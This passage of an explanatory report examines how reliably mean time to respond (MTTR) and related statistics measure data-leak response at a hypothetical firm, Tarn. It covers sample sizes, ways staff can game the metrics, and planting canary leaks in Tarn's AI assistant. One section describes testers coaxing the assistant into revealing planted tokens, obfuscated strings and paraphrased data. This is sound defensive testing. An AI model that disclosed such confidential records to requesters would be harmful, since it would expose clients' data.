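Benninghoff therefore compared geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very long incidents. A geometric mean is the average of the logarithms of the durations, converted back to minutes. Benninghoff simulated 10,000 comparisons and counted an improvement as detected if the second group had a lower geometric mean and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. With 100 incidents in each group and a true 10% cut in duration, about 8% of comparisons detected an improvement.

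The sample-size formula explains why. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithms and each group has *n* incidents, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*). A cut of a fraction *c* lowers every logarithm by

*d* = −ln(1 − *c*)

For a 10% cut, *d* is 0.105, but with 100 incidents in each group the standard error is 0.177. To have a 95% chance of a significant result, *d* must be about 3.6 times the standard error. (The 3.6 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 1.64, for the 95% chance of detection.) Solving for *n* gives

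*n* = 2 × 3.6² × *σ*² / *d*² ≈ 26*σ*² / *d*²

| True cut | Detected with 100 in each group | Needed in each group for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | about 3,700 |
| 25% | 36% | about 490 |
| 50% | 97.5% | about 85 |

The middle column comes from Benninghoff's simulations and the last from the formula. The simulations detected a 10% cut 76% of the time with 2,000 incidents in each group, and 96% of the time with 4,000. Benninghoff therefore gives 4,000 per group as the number needed. A company with 100 incidents a year would take about 80 years to collect enough for both groups.

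Small samples also exaggerate the improvements they do detect. With 100 incidents in each group, the measured fall in response time has to be at least 29% to be statistically significant. If a company's response times truly fell by 10%, it can therefore report a significant improvement only if chance makes the fall look about three times as large.

Tarn has one real leak every five days, or about 18 a quarter. If its response times vary as much as Benninghoff's, they would have to fall by about 70% from one quarter to the next for Tarn to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop. With no real improvement, the geometric mean would still fall by 20% or more in about 30% of quarters, so the directors' figures are weak evidence of improvement.

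### Whether to stop measuring durations

The VOID reports advise organisations to stop using MTTR and similar averages. Nash traces MTTR to factories, where the same parts break repeatedly and take a predictable time to repair. Software incidents vary much more. When VOID repeated the simulation of a 10% cut, only a company with thousands of incidents got fairly reliable results, and even those were sometimes wrong. Nash points out that a company can get more data for its MTTR only by having more incidents.

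VOID also objects that an incident's duration doesn't show how hard it was to understand or how risky it was to fix. Nash proposes recording how many people, teams and tools each incident involves, and studying near misses. At Tarn, a token that the software masked before anyone saw it would be a near miss, and investigating it might reveal as much as investigating a leak.

Reliability engineers still disagree about using MTTR. In a podcast that Google (2026) recorded at a conference for reliability engineers, two guests complained that a keynote had brought MTTR back. One of them, Clint Byrum, said Davidovič had killed it, "and yet the zombie rises again". At an earlier conference, de Vesine and Luck (2025) argued in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter* that engineers can't simply tell a business to stop measuring MTTR and must offer alternatives.

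Benninghoff agrees that organisations should stop using the mean but wants them to keep measuring durations. A company with 100 incidents a year would almost certainly detect a 50% cut in duration by comparing two years. Eighty such companies, split into two groups of 40, could supply enough incidents in one year to detect a 10% difference between the groups. Benninghoff also cites the 2024 DORA report, a survey of 3,000 people about software delivery, as research in which recovery times correlate meaningfully with other performance measures.

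The lognormal assumption may be a weakness, since VOID's 2022 report found that it didn't fit some companies' durations. Benninghoff suspects that those companies mixed very different kinds of incidents, but acknowledges having too little information to know. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) considers durations that follow a power law, where very short incidents are the most common but extremely long ones are far more common than under a bell-shaped distribution. A sample mean would then be even less reliable, but comparing logarithms should still work because the logarithm of a power-law duration has a much shorter tail.

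Benninghoff is right that large changes are detectable, but comparisons between companies will probably work less well for leaks than for outages. Customers can see when a website goes down and comes back, but usually only the company can tell when a leak started, and it can't report leaks it never noticed. Companies also differ in which events they count as the start and end of a response.

A single company such as Tarn can address Nash's objection about needing more incidents by planting harmless leaks in its own assistant. This produces more data without causing more harm.

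### Shorter cases and overlooked leaks

A short incident can do more damage than a long one. Colette Alexander, the other guest on Google's podcast, says some incidents last three weeks and hardly affect a business, while others last ten minutes and hurt it badly. In a leak, a faster response makes no difference once a thief has all the data, as in the example of the stolen payslips.

Faster containment before that point still reduces the harm, so the directors should look at exposure time and the number of affected records instead of MTTR.

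MTTR also does not measure how many incidents there were. The *Incident metrics pulse guide* gives an example in which one awkward incident raises MTTR from 20 to 25 minutes, although the team had fewer incidents and less total downtime than in the month before.

The most serious problem is that MTTR excludes leaks nobody notices. Suppose Tarn's volume rules find its six complex leaks each spring, and the analysts switch those rules off because of false alarms. Tarn would then record only the 12 simple leaks, and its MTTR would fall from 30 hours to 10. A new rule that uncovered old, complex leaks would raise MTTR, even though the programme had improved.

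A new model version or a new token format can make Tarn's detection rules miss more leaks, even if the rules haven't changed. The directors therefore can't assume from unchanged rules that Tarn is still noticing the same share of leaks. Tarn has to test its detection to know whether it has got worse.

### A result from six alerts

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) presents three prototypes that use AI agents for security work. One reduced simulated triage time from 7.5 to 6.0 minutes on six synthetic alerts.

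This is a 20% cut, the same as the cut in Tarn's MTTR. If two separate groups of six alerts varied as much as Benninghoff's incidents, a real cut of this size would be detectable only about 5% of the time. Running the same six alerts with and without the prototype would be a fairer comparison, because differences between the alerts would cancel out. But simulated minutes depend on how long the simulation assumes each step takes, so they can't show how much time real analysts would save.

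The 90 seconds would also be worth little if faster triage wrongly closed more real alerts. Lazer and colleagues present their prototypes to illustrate how such systems behave and how design choices affect them. Six alerts can illustrate a workflow, but they are too few to show that a SOC would respond faster.

### When a time becomes a target

GitLab's *Measuring Success of the SSCS Tier 2 On-Call Program* sets a target of reducing total incident duration by 20–30% within the programme's first year. If a team has 100 incidents a year that vary in length as much as Benninghoff's, it will fail to detect a true 25% cut nearly two-thirds of the time. It may also appear to meet the target by chance.

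People can also meet a target without improving anything. FireHydrant warns that when a metric affects jobs, promotions or bonuses, employees may hesitate to raise problems or may misreport data. De Vesine and Luck argue that MTTR and raw incident counts create perverse incentives. At Tarn, an analyst might acknowledge every alert without reading it, or close a case before searching the old logs.

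Some shortcuts don't require anyone to lie. Suppose 20 cases take an average of 15 hours, and analysts start opening separate cases for minor matters they used to settle in a chat. If they add ten cases that take an hour each, the average becomes

(20 × 15 + 10 × 1) / 30 ≈ 10.3 hours

MTTR has fallen by almost a third, although every original case took as long as before.

For each target, Tarn can also track something that reveals the likely shortcut:

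| Target | Possible shortcut | How Tarn could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Faster acknowledgement | Acknowledge without reading | Measure the time from acknowledgement to the first logged action |
| Faster resolution | Close before the investigation is complete | Count reopened cases and recheck a sample of closed ones |
| Lower average | Open many trivial cases | Report the number of cases at each severity level |
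| Fewer incidents | Dismiss real leaks as false alarms | Reread dismissed cases and plant test leaks |
| Shorter exposure | Date the start of leaks too late | Have a second person date a sample |

These checks also take time, and analysts may learn to game them. It's safer to use response times to find delays than to reward individual analysts for responding quickly. Tarn may still need time limits, for instance because clients' contracts require them, but it can set them for the whole service and keep them out of individual performance reviews.

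### Medians, percentiles and open cases

The median and the 90th percentile describe typical and slow cases better than the mean, but they vary by chance, so Tarn should report them with confidence intervals. For 18 leaks, a simple 95% interval for the median runs from the fifth-shortest time to the fifth-longest. If those times are 35 and 150 minutes and the sample median is 60, the true median could plausibly be anywhere between 35 and 150, so a fall to 50 minutes the next quarter would be little evidence that responses had become faster.

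Estimating the 90th percentile requires more cases. There is a 15% chance (0.9¹⁸) that the response times for all 18 leaks are below the true 90th percentile. Tarn would need at least 29 leaks to be 95% sure that its slowest response time is above it.

*When the Clock Starts Ticking*, an analysis of recovery times, includes incidents that were still open at its cut-off date. Tarn can do the same by drawing a Kaplan–Meier curve for each quarter, which would show the share of leaks still uncontained after an hour, a day and so on.

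These curves also need confidence intervals. If 9 of 18 leaks were still uncontained after an hour in the spring and 5 of 18 in the summer, the share fell by 22 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 53 points to a rise of 9, so the data don't rule out a slight worsening.

### Planting harmless leaks

To plant a leak, Tarn can use a canary record or, as in its playbook drills, a key to an empty storage folder. A tester then gets the assistant to reveal it through an ordinary request. The leaks should include a plain token, a token with spaces between its characters, a paraphrased made-up salary, and a record that appears in another client's conversation. If Tarn tests only the leaks that are easiest to catch, it won't learn whether it can catch the others.

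Tarn can run two versions of this test. In the cheaper one, software plants hundreds of leaks, checks whether each raises an alert, and withdraws the alerts before an analyst sees them. This measures how often the detection rules miss a leak. In a full drill, the alert goes to analysts who don't know that the leak is planted, so Tarn can also time their response. A coordinator who knows the leak is planted intervenes before anyone notifies a client or shuts down the assistant.

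Tarn knows exactly when a planted leak started, so it can calculate the exposure time. If nobody notices the leak, Tarn should count it as uncontained until the end of the quarter, because leaving it out would repeat the main fault of MTTR.

The missed-leak rate also helps Tarn estimate how many real leaks it overlooked. Suppose it plants 40 leaks and misses eight, or 20%. If Tarn noticed 18 real leaks in the same quarter, it probably overlooked about four or five more, because 18 ÷ 0.8 = 22.5. But the 95% interval for the missed-leak rate runs from about 10% to 35%, so the number of overlooked leaks could be from 2 to 10. The estimate also assumes that real leaks are as easy to notice as planted ones, which is probably optimistic.

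Forty planted leaks would be enough to detect a serious failure, such as a rule that has stopped working, but not a modest improvement. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the missed-leak rate from 20% to 10%, Tarn would need about 200 planted leaks in each quarter. That many is practical for the automatic version but not for full drills.

### A quarterly review at Tarn

Suppose the reviewers find that Tarn's definitions and mix of cases didn't change as MTTR fell from 30 to 24 hours, and that about 20% of 200 planted leaks went unnoticed in each quarter. The fall could still easily be due to chance, so the reviewers divide the mean exposure time of the 18 real leaks in each quarter into stages. Means vary a lot, but unlike medians, the means for the stages add up to the overall mean, so the reviewers can see how much each stage contributes.

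| Stage | Spring mean | Summer mean |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the leak to alert | 30 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Alert to acknowledgement | 14 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Acknowledgement to approval request | 20 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Approval request to decision | 62 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Decision to containment | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Total exposure | 132 minutes | 126 minutes |

Analysts took ten minutes less to acknowledge alerts in the summer, a fall of 71%. A fall this large is unlikely to be chance, even with 18 leaks a quarter. The analysts probably started work sooner too. If they had only tapped "acknowledge" sooner and started work at the same time as before, the next stage would have become about ten minutes longer, and it didn't.

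The faster start made little difference to clients, because total exposure fell by only 5%. More than half of the remaining time is spent waiting for the incident commander's approval. Decisions took an average of nine minutes for the 12 leaks during working hours and three hours for the six at night or at weekends.

The reviewers compare three changes. Halving the acknowledgment time again would save two minutes per leak. Raising alerts twice as early would save about 15 minutes, but it would require new rules and probably cause more false alarms. Shortening the approval wait could save up to an hour.

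In 15 of the 18 leaks, including five of the six outside working hours, the analysts asked permission only to switch off one connector. This interrupts a small part of the service, and Tarn can undo it in minutes. In the other three, they asked to shut the assistant down for all 240 clients.

The reviewers decide to let the analyst on duty switch off a single connector without approval, and to keep the approval gate for a shutdown. If the other waits stay the same, the average wait for approval becomes

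(2 × 9 + 1 × 180) / 18 = 11 minutes

and mean exposure falls from 126 minutes to 71. A deputy for the commander would shorten the remaining waits, but the reviewers leave that for later so that they can measure one change at a time.

Comparing the next quarter's real leaks with the summer's wouldn't reliably test the new rule. With 18 leaks in each quarter, Tarn would have only about a 28% chance of detecting a fall from 126 minutes to 71, a cut of about 44%. Anything else that changed between the quarters could also affect the comparison.

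Full drills at night show the new rule's effect more clearly because the rule matters most then. If the other stages take as long at night as by day, a leak that needs a connector switched off lasts about 240 minutes under the old rule and 60 under the new one. Even if durations vary as much as Benninghoff's, Tarn needs only about 13 drills under each rule to have a four-in-five chance of detecting this difference. It can run all 26 in a quarter at two a week.

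Before each drill night, a random draw decides which rule applies, so a new analyst or a quiet month affects both groups about equally. The new rule applies on all other nights, so few real leaks will have to wait for approval because of the test.

The reviewers write down in advance that they will keep the new rule if the geometric mean of exposure in its drills is at most half that under the old rule, the difference is statistically significant, and analysts switch off connectors needlessly no more than five times in the quarter. They include the last condition because analysts who can act alone may act too readily on false alarms.

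Tarn should keep timing real leaks during the test. If analysts contain planted leaks within an hour but similar real leaks at night still take four hours, they may have learnt to recognise the drills.
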